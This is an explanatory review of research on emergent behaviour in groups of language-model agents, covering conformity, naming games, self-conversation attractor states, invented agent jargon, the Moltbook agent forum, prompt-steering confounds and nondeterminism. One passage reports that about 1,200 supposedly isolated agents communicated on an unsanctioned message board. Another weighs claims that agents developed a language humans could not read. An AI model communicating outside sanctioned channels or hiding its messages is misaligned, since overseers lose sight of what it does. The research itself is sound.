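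Okawa then used tasks with no right answer, such as choosing between the letters O and I, or deciding whether Jane or John should do certain jobs. Across 11 models, the results broadly followed the magnet equation, with β equal to 1 divided by the sampling temperature. A low temperature and a small initial bias were enough to make the group nearly unanimous.

Some of that near-unanimity may come from the lower temperature rather than the debate, because lowering the temperature also makes an individual agent more consistent. The agent in the example above, which picks A 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, would pick it 88% of the time at 0.1 before reading any messages. The fair baseline is therefore the first round at the same temperature. In the portfolio and judging experiments, the bias grew after that round, which suggests that reading other agents' answers added to it. But Okawa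 didn't test whether the bias would also grow if agents revised their answers alone.

The estimates for individual models add to this concern. On the task with Jane and John, the GPT models had a negative value for following others, meaning they tended to move away from the group's choice. Yet groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents became nearly unanimous on that task at low temperatures, so individual preference is a more likely cause of their agreement than conformity.

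The effect of temperature may also depend on the set-up. De Marzo and colleagues saw no substantial difference in how strongly agents followed the majority at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0.

Okawa also compared groups of three identical agents with mixed groups of GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek agents. As Okawa varied an artificial preference for one letter, the final value of m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in the identical groups, but only from −0.5 to 0.2 in the mixed ones. Mixing reduced the shared bias because models that differ in their preferences and in how readily they follow others partly cancel each other out. Okawa closely predicted the mixed groups' results using estimates from the identical groups alone, so the reduction required no new behaviour from the agents.

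### Predicting a group from a single agent

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether a group's behaviour can be predicted from its members' individual choices. The three researchers behind the original naming game study and a fourth colleague returned to the game, using Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 different records. For each record, the researchers had the model calculate the probability of choosing each word. They stored these probabilities in a table and used it to simulate whole groups without running the model again.

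These simulations closely matched groups that ran on the actual models, so a complete set of single-agent responses was enough to reproduce the group's behaviour. The method also took little enough computation for the researchers to run 1,000 simulations for each of 11 word pairs, using groups of 24.

Interaction strengthened some of the agents' initial preferences, reversed others, and created biases where there had been none. Llama agents, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his".

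As in the small model, larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the group grew. The group size at which every run ended with the same word ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

For very large groups, the researchers replaced the simulation with an equation:

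dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with record k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with record i will have record k after meeting an agent with record j. The first term counts agents that leave record k, and the second counts those that arrive at it. The equation shows which conventions are stable and also explains the exceptions. Large Llama groups settled on neither "less" nor "more" because neither convention is stable for that model.

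This approach works only when messages are very simple. With ten words instead of two, there would be more than ten billion possible records, and in an ordinary conversation almost every record is unique.

### Agreement in ordinary conversation

Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, looked for regularities in conversations where two agents exchange arguments. Two copies of a small open model received opposing personas and discussed a choice between two options, such as whether a manager should prioritise a business goal or avoiding harm. The study used three models from 2025 and 2026 and up to 300 scenarios from each of five collections. Each conversation lasted ten rounds, and the analysis covered only pairs that initially disagreed.

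Individual conversations were hard to predict, but the average across many followed a simple pattern. Suppose that in each round, a disagreeing pair comes to agree with probability b and an agreeing pair falls out again with probability a. The share of pairs that agree after t rounds is then

p(t) = [b / (a + b)] × [1 − (1 − a − b)ᵗ]

For example, if a is 5% and b is 20%, 20% of pairs agree after one round, 46% after three and 75% after ten. The researchers estimated a and b from recorded conversations. The formula's predictions were off by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 when assuming that agreement would stay constant.

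Simhi and colleagues also looked for signs of agreement in the models' internal activity. When an agent changed its answer to match its partner's, its internal activity still differed from that of agents that had agreed all along, though the difference shrank over the next few turns. The researchers conclude that models express agreement before their internal states fully reflect it. The difference might also arise because the agent's context still contained its own arguments for the opposite view.

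The formula describes these conversations well, but it does not predict them from the agents' individual behaviour. To make such a prediction, researchers would have to estimate a and b by showing prepared arguments to single agents, then check the result against live conversations.

### Does a predictable outcome still count as emergent?

In their original study, Flint Ashery and colleagues wrote that collective bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". The follow-up deduced it from isolated agents, but only by testing them with every possible history. A single agent given the right history would favour M too. The group produces such histories, which an agent working alone would never have.

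Whether a group's convention or bias is weakly emergent, meaning that only simulation can reveal it, depends on the case. For a naming game with 24 agents, the researchers had to simulate the group even though they had the full table of responses. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, anyone who knows the majority force can calculate the final balance of opinion with one short equation, so that outcome is not weakly emergent.

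These conventions are effects of interaction, even when a researcher can predict them. If the agents in the small model could not see one another's choices, the share choosing A would stay at 55% instead of rising to 98%. Similarly, Llama agents that never met would continue to choose M about half the time. Testing a model only on its first answers can therefore miss a bias that appears once copies of it start to interact.

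## What happens when agents talk for a long time without a fixed task?

Agents that talk freely for a long time often fall into repetitive exchanges or pick up shared phrases. Their behaviour depends heavily on the underlying model. It is well documented in several cases, but researchers have rarely run the comparison that would show whether conversation caused it.

### Two copies of one model

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a report on the model. In one test it describes, researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them only an open-ended prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Some ended in Sanskrit phrases,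 strings of emoji or messages containing only "[Silence]".

Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a condition that many conversations end up in, and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, "consciousness" appeared in every one, an average of 96 times. "Eternal" appeared in all but one and "love" in 95%. Some of the averages are misleading. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total.

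Anthropic ran a similar test on several of its models for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The blissful ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Newer models drifted too, but to other places:

| Model | Most common topic | Typical ending |
|---|---|---|
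| Claude Opus 4.6 | How far the exchange is a performance (46%) | Messages of a single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular discussion of being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5% for the two models in the table. The summary *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* reports a figure of about 35% for Opus 4. This is consistent with the 90% to 100% in the first test, because agents can discuss consciousness without making it their main topic.

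### Why do these conversations drift?

This pattern may arise because the agents amplify each other. Jake Eaton, who interviewed two Anthropic researchers for *Claude Finds God*, called it "some sort of feedback loop". If each message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first. But a feedback loop doesn't necessarily require a second agent, since a model that keeps adding to its own text could escalate in the same way.

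Another possibility is that the model prefers this state and steers towards it. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, it described the exchanges as positive and joyous, but a model may describe a state as joyous without having tried to reach it. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they typically stopped after about seven turns, before any of the spiritual material appeared, which is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for the state.

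The early exits suggest a simpler explanation for the strangest endings. In the main tests, the program kept prompting the agents for another message even after they had said goodbye. With nothing left to discuss and no way to stop, they may have had little to write except farewells and symbols. In one Mythos Preview conversation, the copies wrote a sonnet together and then exchanged goodbyes for several turns, each promising to let the other have the last word.

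Opus 4 also reached the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role and an auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. The lack of a task therefore can't be the whole explanation. The differences between models suggest that training determines where a conversation drifts, although neither system card identifies which part of the training is responsible.

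Both open-ended tests paired each model only with itself. In the debates between different models described earlier, agents became more alike but stayed distinguishable, though they had a topic to argue about. To learn whether a partner matters in free conversation, researchers would need to test mixed pairs and single models that write the same number of messages alone.

### Shared slang in simulated towns

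In September 2026, several news outlets covered a study of agents' language by Emergence, an AI company in New York. The company ran eight simulated towns with ten agents each for 16 days. The agents had jobs, memories, votes, a currency and more than 120 tools. In each of seven towns, all ten agents ran on one model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth town mixed models. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

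SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) gives some of the phrases they used:

| Phrase | Agents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "name-first" | Claude | Taking personal responsibility for a claim |
| "clean null" | OpenAI | A verified absence of a signal, treated as evidence |
| "forge-smith" | DeepSeek | An agent that builds tools for others |
| "cold read" | Mixed town | A check by someone with no stake in the result |
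| "the ledger remembers" | Mistral | Past actions are on record and affect reputation |

"Cold read" appeared 1,472 times and "the ledger remembers" more than 5,000 times. With ten agents over 16 days, each agent used the second phrase more than 30 times a day on average, which suggests it was a stock phrase more than a considered remark.

SmarterArticles reports these counts without explaining how Emergence identified the terms. "Cold read" and "ledger" are ordinary English, so a simple word count would include ordinary uses. A phrase is better evidence of shared slang if other agents start using it only after reading it, and if the same model rarely uses it in towns where no agent has introduced it. Baronchelli (2026), one of the researchers behind the naming-game studies, describes part of this pattern in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. One agent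 introduced an expression, others adopted it, and soon they were using it without explanation.

### Was it a secret language?

The Euronews headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) overstates the evidence. As Baronchelli points out, the study doesn't show that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid what they were saying. Most of the reported phrases combine familiar words. For example, one Claude agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The sentence makes sense once the reader knows that "cold hands" are independent reviewers.

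Euronews also reports that up to half the messages became unintelligible to humans, which is roughly right for the least readable towns. According to SmarterArticles, human reviewers couldn't follow about 55% of messages from Gemini agents in the first days, 50% from OpenAI agents, over 40% from Claude agents and 20% from DeepSeek agents. Messages from Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly readable.

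A message can be unreadable without containing slang. Baronchelli notes that some messages were merely compressed, while others used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. High figures within days could mean that slang spreads fast, or that some models write obscurely from the start. If agents had built up a shared vocabulary gradually, their first messages should have been easy to read, so scoring the messages that each agent wrote before reading any others would help to distinguish the two explanations.

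The press had told a similar story in 2017, after Facebook researchers trained two agents to negotiate without rewarding them for writing proper English. The agents' messages turned into repetitive strings, so the researchers changed the training. News reports described this as a company shutting down a secret language in alarm.

Some of the vocabulary may have come from the towns. SmarterArticles points out that agents with reputation scores have more reason to talk about trust. *Emergence World* (2026) describes an earlier season of the same project, in which the program rebuilt each agent's system prompt every turn with the agent's name, its profession, and sections on the town's landmarks and residents. Words that appear in every agent's prompt could become common without passing from one agent to another. Emergence has published its configuration files, so outsiders can check for such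 words, but as of September 2026 it had not released the full transcripts.

Models may invent jargon without another agent to talk to. A June 2026 note by Belshaw reports that Anthropic saw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use invented jargon during long training runs, then return to normal language when answering people. The note's summary doesn't mention a second agent.

*AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) also reports that agents used less slang when different models took part. Copies of one model may tend towards the same odd phrases, which would help those phrases spread. But Emergence ran each town once, and only one town mixed models, so the difference could also be due to chance. Experiments designed around the question may give better evidence. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform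 for studying how communication evolves in populations of agents.

### Poems and shared notes

Cognizant (2026) describes another open-ended project, a simulated world called TerraLingua, where one agent's habit of writing poetry spread through about 28 generations of its descendants. They wrote nearly 6,000 poems and adopted the motto "ALL ARE POETS". The first poet had a name but no personality instructions, so its prompt did not assign it the role. It is unclear how often an agent in that world would take up poetry without reading any, or whether a second run would produce poets.

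*The agents, they just want to talk* describes a small, informal test in which a blogger called snats put five GPT-5.6 agents in a shared folder and told them to wait for a task that never came. The agents competed for a limited supply of tokens and later began to send one another notes about collaborating. However, their instructions had told them to read the files they found and to leave "observations, questions, or useful updates", so the prompt can easily explain why they wrote notes. The cooperative content of the notes is more informative.

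### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), it is open only to AI agents, which register with a software key and may link their accounts to a human operator. Within days of launch, agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, calling for the end of humanity and planning a private language. By late March, the site reported 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments.

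Researchers disagree about whether the conversations on Moltbook were between agents acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no human users. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that its data, covering 61 days of activity, can't distinguish agents that act on their own from those a person directs or operates.

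There are good reasons to doubt that agents wrote everything posted on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an investigation by the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. The news outlet 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist.

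### How much did people prompt?

Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. Most agents on the site used software called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read and perhaps post. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which should make its posts less regular. For each account, Li calculated

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

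Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. The other roughly 46,000 accounts in the data had too few posts to classify.

The timing of posts is an imperfect guide to who is in control. An agent that woke every four hours and posted half the time, at random, would score about 0.7, in the uncertain range, even if no person ever intervened. Conversely, a person can schedule advertisements at regular intervals. The accounts that Li classed as autonomous posted a median of 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours wakes only six times a day, so some of these accounts may have been running on faster scripts.

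Li tested the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown, after which every account had to log in again. Accounts with irregular timing dominated the first six hours after the restart, which Li attributes to people reconnecting their agents by hand. But the share of regular accounts rose from 9.2% around the shutdown to 47.9% in the first days after it. Li attributes that rise to regular agents not needing to be reconnected by hand, which contradicts the first explanation. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but the evidence that many accounts were not independent agents does not depend on them.

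Li also looked for the first post on each of six viral themes and found none from a clearly autonomous account. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion each began with an account that posted irregularly. The first hostile post about humanity came from an account in the uncertain range, but such posts became about one-seventh as common after the shutdown. The phrase "my human" appeared in the site's instructions to agents. The origin of talk about a secret language was unclear. The first post does not show who spread a theme, since agents could have taken up one that a person started.

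Agents on the site seldom answered one another, so they had few chances for mutual influence, which is a further problem for claims about group behaviour. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on a post by the first only about 1% of the time. Four accounts, probably run by one operator, wrote 32% of the comments in the early data. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also found shallow conversations in the first three and a half days.

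Apparent learning may also have a simpler cause. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) traces patterns in the discussions to features of the OpenClaw software and suggests that agents were mostly responding to whatever text was in front of them, since they had no lasting social memory. Ideas could still spread across the site as agents reused and changed one another's posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) notes that without a similar sample from a human forum, researchers can't tell which patterns are specific to agents.

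### What uncontrolled observation can show

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. This finding matters even without a control group because developers need to prevent or monitor such behaviour. Observing long-running systems can also reveal behaviour that a ten-minute experiment would miss.

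Estimating how common a behaviour is requires counting the cases where it did not happen. Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model, which makes that count possible, at least for its test conditions. A viral screenshot or a memorable family of poets cannot show how common a behaviour is, because people chose it for being unusual.

Showing that interaction caused the behaviour is even harder, because it requires a comparison with agents that can't read one another's messages. If 60% of the agents in a town used the same odd phrase after two weeks, but 55% used it in otherwise identical towns where no messages got through, conversation would account for only five percentage points.

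Researchers could also replay a town without the message that introduced the phrase. Either test would need many towns, because one chance remark early on can affect all ten agents.

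## How much of the behaviour comes from the prompt?

Prompts account for a large part of many reported group effects, sometimes because the prompt already contains the result. When researchers reran five group experiments without leading instructions or other cues, four of the results weakened. But an effect that depends on the prompt can still be a real group effect, because interaction between agents can magnify a small difference in wording.

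A prompt can produce apparently emergent behaviour in several ways. In this table's invented examples, a third agent, Chloe, has joined Ana and Ben's discussion of the cracked footbridge.

| What the prompt does | Leading version | More neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Names the behaviour | "Work together and reach a consensus." | "Discuss the problem, then give your own recommendation." |
| Hides an instruction in a persona | "You are Ben, an engineer who always wants an inspection first." | "You are Ben, an engineer." |
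| Suggests social roles | "You are Ana, the team leader. Ben and Chloe are your colleagues." | "You are Agent A. Other agents may write messages." |
| Favours one speaker | "So far: Ana proposed closing the bridge, and the others commented." | Every message in full, with a new speaking order each round |
| Gives a judge the desired answer | "Give high marks for teamwork and caution." | "Score how safe and practical the plan is." |

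No wording is completely neutral, but the versions on the right no longer contain the behaviour that the researcher hopes to observe.

### Instructions that contain the result

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, propose a test for instructions in the prompt. An instruction fails if the experiment would still run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. In a study of rumours, an instruction to interact with neighbours passes because the simulation needs it, but an instruction to show confirmation bias fails. Riedl's instruction to "complement the group" would probably fail too.

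For a September 2026 version of their study, Zhou and colleagues collected 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers. They had six recent models judge whether the available prompts steered agents towards the behaviour under study. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the simulations for excessive steering. This is a rough estimate, since GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. The models also tended to flag personality traits, which human reviewers considered a legitimate way to make agents differ.

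A model may recognise the experiment even without a leading instruction. Barrie and Törnberg raised this concern about the naming game. Six models correctly identified what a simulation was testing in 65% of cases.

Rerunning an experiment gives stronger evidence than reading its prompts. In one simulation, 30 GPT-3.5-turbo agents discussed a false news story for 20 rounds. The original prompt stated that people often show confirmation bias and that the agent "should demonstrate a similar tendency". By the end, 56% of the agents believed the story. When Zhou and colleagues deleted the instruction, 33% did. With paraphrased prompts, the gap was 16 points, so it did not depend on one particular wording. The instruction explains much of the belief but not all. The rerun did not test what the model would believe after reading the story alone, so the rest could come from that or from conversation.

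In another experiment, 15 agents passed a message down a chain, with an instruction to relay it "as accurately as possible". Without that phrase, the meaning drifted faster. The accuracy that earlier researchers had observed therefore came partly from the prompt.

Two more results weakened, one on following a majority and one on taking sides among friends and enemies, but those reruns changed much more than the instructions. In the friendship experiment, agents had to infer relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt, and they wrote out their opinions for a program to score instead of choosing "positive" or "negative". The fifth result held up. In a growing social network, a few agents still gained far more friends than the rest, even when newcomers could not see how many friends each agent had. All five original studies broke at least one of the researchers' principles,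 so they don't show how often results in the field would fail.

### Personas that contain instructions

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied debates in which two copies of a weaker model spoke before a stronger one. They measured how often the stronger model's answer won on questions the two sides would have answered differently alone. They then gave the stronger model either an agreeable or a disagreeable persona. Across ten pairs of models, its answer won about 21 percentage points more often with the disagreeable persona.

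These personas combined a personality description with instructions about changing answers. The agreeable one included "favour updating your answer toward compromise", and the disagreeable one included "resist updating your answer unless strong counter-evidence is provided". When Xu and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash with prompts that only named the trait, the gap averaged 4 points over four benchmarks. With the original personas, the same models had shown gaps of 18 points on one of those benchmarks and 21 on another. Most of the effect therefore seems to have come from the explicit instructions about changing answers.

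Even details irrelevant to the task can affect a model's performance. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested personas that gave only details such as a name or a favourite colour. Depending on the model and the detail, these personas significantly changed performance on 14% to 59% of tasks. A group whose members have different names may therefore behave differently from a group without names.

### Names and speaking order

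Names and labels can also change how agents treat one another, as happened in El Kandoussi's groups when the agents had real model names. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that labelling an answer as an agent's own or a peer's influences how agents respond to it in a debate. Agents were much more likely to defer to peers than to cling to their own answers. Removing the labels forces them to treat all the answers alike.

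Speaking order can matter even more. In Xu and colleagues' debates without personas, the stronger agent's answer won 80% of disagreements when it spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Only the first speaker gives an opening answer without reading anyone else's. Group accuracy differed much less, at 68.8% when the stronger agent spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

Speaking order affects only some outcomes. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for three agents. Order influenced the attitudes they expressed early on, but the differences had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks. In *CalBench* (2026), where agents arranged meetings, speaking first affected an agent's privacy but not the quality of their schedules.

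### Can a change of wording alter a group's behaviour?

Researchers have long known that trivial changes to a prompt can affect a single model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes early work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who measured in 2023 how spacing, capital letters and separators affected scores.

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether interaction makes such effects larger. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing in each round to cooperate or defect. Players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got nothing. Every agent had a persona that aimed to maximise its long-term payoff, exploit patterns in its opponent's behaviour and stay competitive.

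Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written as ordinary sentences, and 23.0% of the time when it was a bulleted list. The wording also differed slightly, because the prose version ended with "while staying competitive", while the list gave "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, which may have made competition more prominent.

The same change in wording shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27 points when it played against four simple programs. Playing against another agent also increased the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it slightly for DeepSeek V3.2.

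Retaliation could explain the increase. Suppose a new wording raises an agent's chance of defecting unprovoked from 1% to 10% in each round. Against a program that always cooperates, the agent's cooperation falls from 99% to 90%. If two such agents play each other, and both defect for the rest of the game once either has defected, their average cooperation over ten rounds falls from 91% to 42%, a drop of 49 points compared with nine against the program.

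Ye and colleagues' comparison does not isolate this process, though. Both agents in a pair had the new wording, and three of the four programs never reacted to the agent's moves. The prompts also described the opponent differently. Agents in pairs read that the other player was a model with "the same prompt framing", which gave them a reason to expect similar behaviour.

Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk changed cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents by up to 19 points. Changing how the prompt presented the history of play, for example from a table to sentences, changed it by up to 6 points and had no significant effect on the other three models.

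Many paraphrases of a prompt barely change how models behave. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that paraphrasing moved the results of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in social dilemmas by about 2 points on average. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased questions. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring that rejects correct answers phrased in unexpected ways.

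A small change in wording can also change the meaning. In *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*, Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) used an early version of ChatGPT to simulate 100 people deciding each day whether to stay at home during an epidemic. Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" it made no significant difference, but replacing "knows" with "learns" cut the share of agents going out by about 10 percentage points at the same level of infection. People who have just learned of a danger may well be more cautious, so the drop is not necessarily a flaw in the model.

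Some results change considerably when the prompt is reworded, even if its meaning stays the same. In one scenario in *Read and Ignore* (2026), which gave agents no specific task, a Qwen agent said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one paraphrase and 100% with another. This was a small pilot, and the general type of outcome stayed the same for each model. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), paraphrasing moved scores by 1 to 13 points, and changing the agents' design moved them by 3 to 24. A study that tries only one wording could therefore mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of design.

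### What does a model judge reward?

Many studies use a language model to score what a group produces. If the personas encourage agents to mention several viewpoints and the scoring prompt awards marks for doing so, the personas will raise the score even if the work is no better.

Judges also have biases. According to *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), researchers have found that judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from their own model. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shift when only the order of the scoring criteria or the labels for the scores change.

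A judge's preference for its own model's answers should largely cancel out if every group runs on that model. A preference for longer answers may not cancel out, because *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that personas make answers longer. Even so, answers written with a persona won only 22% to 36% of comparisons with answers written without one, depending on the model. Researchers can compare answers of similar length, but this removes part of the effect they want to measure, because the persona causes the extra length.

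A program can strip names and role labels from the text before scoring to keep the judge blind to the experimental condition. The writing style may still reveal the condition, so researchers can check by asking the judge to guess which condition each text came from.

### Controls for prompt effects

Each of the following controls tests a different explanation.

| Control | If the result stays the same, it did not depend on | Main limitation |
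|---|---|---|
| Empty system prompt | The instructions or personas | If the result disappears, any part of the prompt could be responsible |
| Several paraphrases | One particular wording | Every version may contain the same leading instruction |
| Placebo personas of equal length | The content of the personas | Irrelevant text may also affect the agents |
| Personas swapped between agents | Which agent had which persona | A persona may work differently with another model |
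| Judge blind to condition | The judge knowing which group wrote the text | Style may reveal the group |

A *placebo persona* is text that takes up the same space as a persona but gives the agent no relevant identity or instructions. *The Quine Test* (2026) used 529 words about ocean currents as its placebo. In *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 played an investor with an assigned persona. The agent was given the persona's instructions once at the start, the same instructions repeated at every step, or a repeated legal notice of the same length instead. A classifier then estimated the probability that the agent's reasoning fitted the persona. The average was 66.5% with the instructions given once, 87.3% with the repeated instructions and 62.7% with the legal notice. The improvement therefore came from the content of the reminder rather than the extra text.

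Placebos can have effects of their own. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model attempted a problem after reading solutions to unrelated ones. Of its 192 wrong answers, 104 matched an answer in those solutions. A persona written for a different agent can also serve as a placebo, but *PsyAgent* (2026) points out that this may introduce contradictory cues.

When each model has a different persona, swapping the personas can show whether the persona or the model causes a difference in behaviour. Suppose a Llama agent called Ana assigns tasks in 40% of its messages and a Qwen agent called Ben does so in 10%. If swapping the personas also swaps the rates, the personas explain the difference. If Llama still assigns most of the tasks, the difference comes from the models. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) avoids mixing the two effects by giving agents no personas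 and using different models to make them differ.

### Can a prompted behaviour be emergent?

Prompts are part of any system of agents. Even an agent with an empty system prompt has habits from training and receives the other agents' messages. A company that deploys a team of agents needs to know what the team will do with its actual prompts, and an unexpected group effect can matter to users even if different wording would have prevented it. Zhou and colleagues accept this point, and their principles apply to claims about human society, not to studies of what a particular group of agents does.

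A prompt can cause behaviour without specifying it. In Smallville, Isabella's memory already contained the plan for a party, but the other residents' descriptions did not specify that they would hear about it. The prompt in the naming game gave agents a reason to match their partners but no reason to prefer M. An instruction to reach a consensus partly specifies the behaviour, because it tells the agents to agree but not what to agree on.

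Researchers can measure what conversation adds by using the same four-version comparison as for personas, with the instruction in place of the personas. In the fake-news rerun, the instruction to show confirmation bias raised belief from 33% to 56% among agents that talked. If it raised belief from only 30% to 35% among agents that did not talk, the instruction would add 23 points with conversation and 5 without it, so 18 points would depend on the combination. That would be a real group effect, even though an explicit instruction set it off. If the instruction instead raised belief from 30% to 53% without conversation, talking would not have strengthened its effect.

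Sensitivity to wording mainly limits how far a result generalises. Ye and colleagues call a claim "implementation-sensitive" if a change that should be irrelevant, such as the use of bullet points, substantially alters the conclusion. Their GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time when given one version of the persona, but a researcher who had tried only that version would have been wrong to conclude that GPT-5.2 agents generally cooperate.

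## How can an effect of conversation be told from chance?

To count as real, an effect of conversation has to be distinguishable from the differences between repeated runs of the same group. These differences are often large, so detecting even a moderate effect can take hundreds of runs of each condition, whereas the Smallville simulation ran once.

### Sources of variation

| Source | Example | What helps |
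|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Ana's first word is "Repair" instead of "Close" | Many runs |
| Rounding at temperature zero | Two nearly tied tokens swap places when a server is busy | Many runs, or full control of the computer |
| Early turns | The first proposal steers everything that follows | Treating each run as one observation |
| Choice of questions | An effect appears on one task but not on another | Many questions, the same ones in every condition |
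| Unannounced model changes | A provider updates a model halfway through a study | Running all conditions in the same period, in random order |

Repeating a run on the same question doesn't show whether the result holds for other questions. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, had copies of one model discuss how to divide a budget. Agents that had discussed a workforce budget scored lower on a later conformity test than agents that had not talked. Discussing a budget for community grants made almost no difference. A study that used only one of these topics could have found either a lower score or almost no change, depending on the topic.

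The same study shows how a change of model can be mistaken for an effect of conversation. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek, they used one model identifier for the runs with conversation and another for the runs without. Any difference between the two sets of runs could therefore come from the model. Even using the same identifier throughout doesn't guarantee the same model, because a company can change the software behind it at any time.

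### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The rounding differences mentioned earlier arise because the order in which a computer adds numbers can affect the total. If it starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces variation in a model's results to server load. The number of requests in a batch affects how the chip splits up its sums, so results can differ between busy and quiet times. The paper offers this in place of a common explanation, that the parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order.

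The engineers sent Qwen3 235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. They all matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of the sums the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this fix raised the processing time from 26 seconds to 42.

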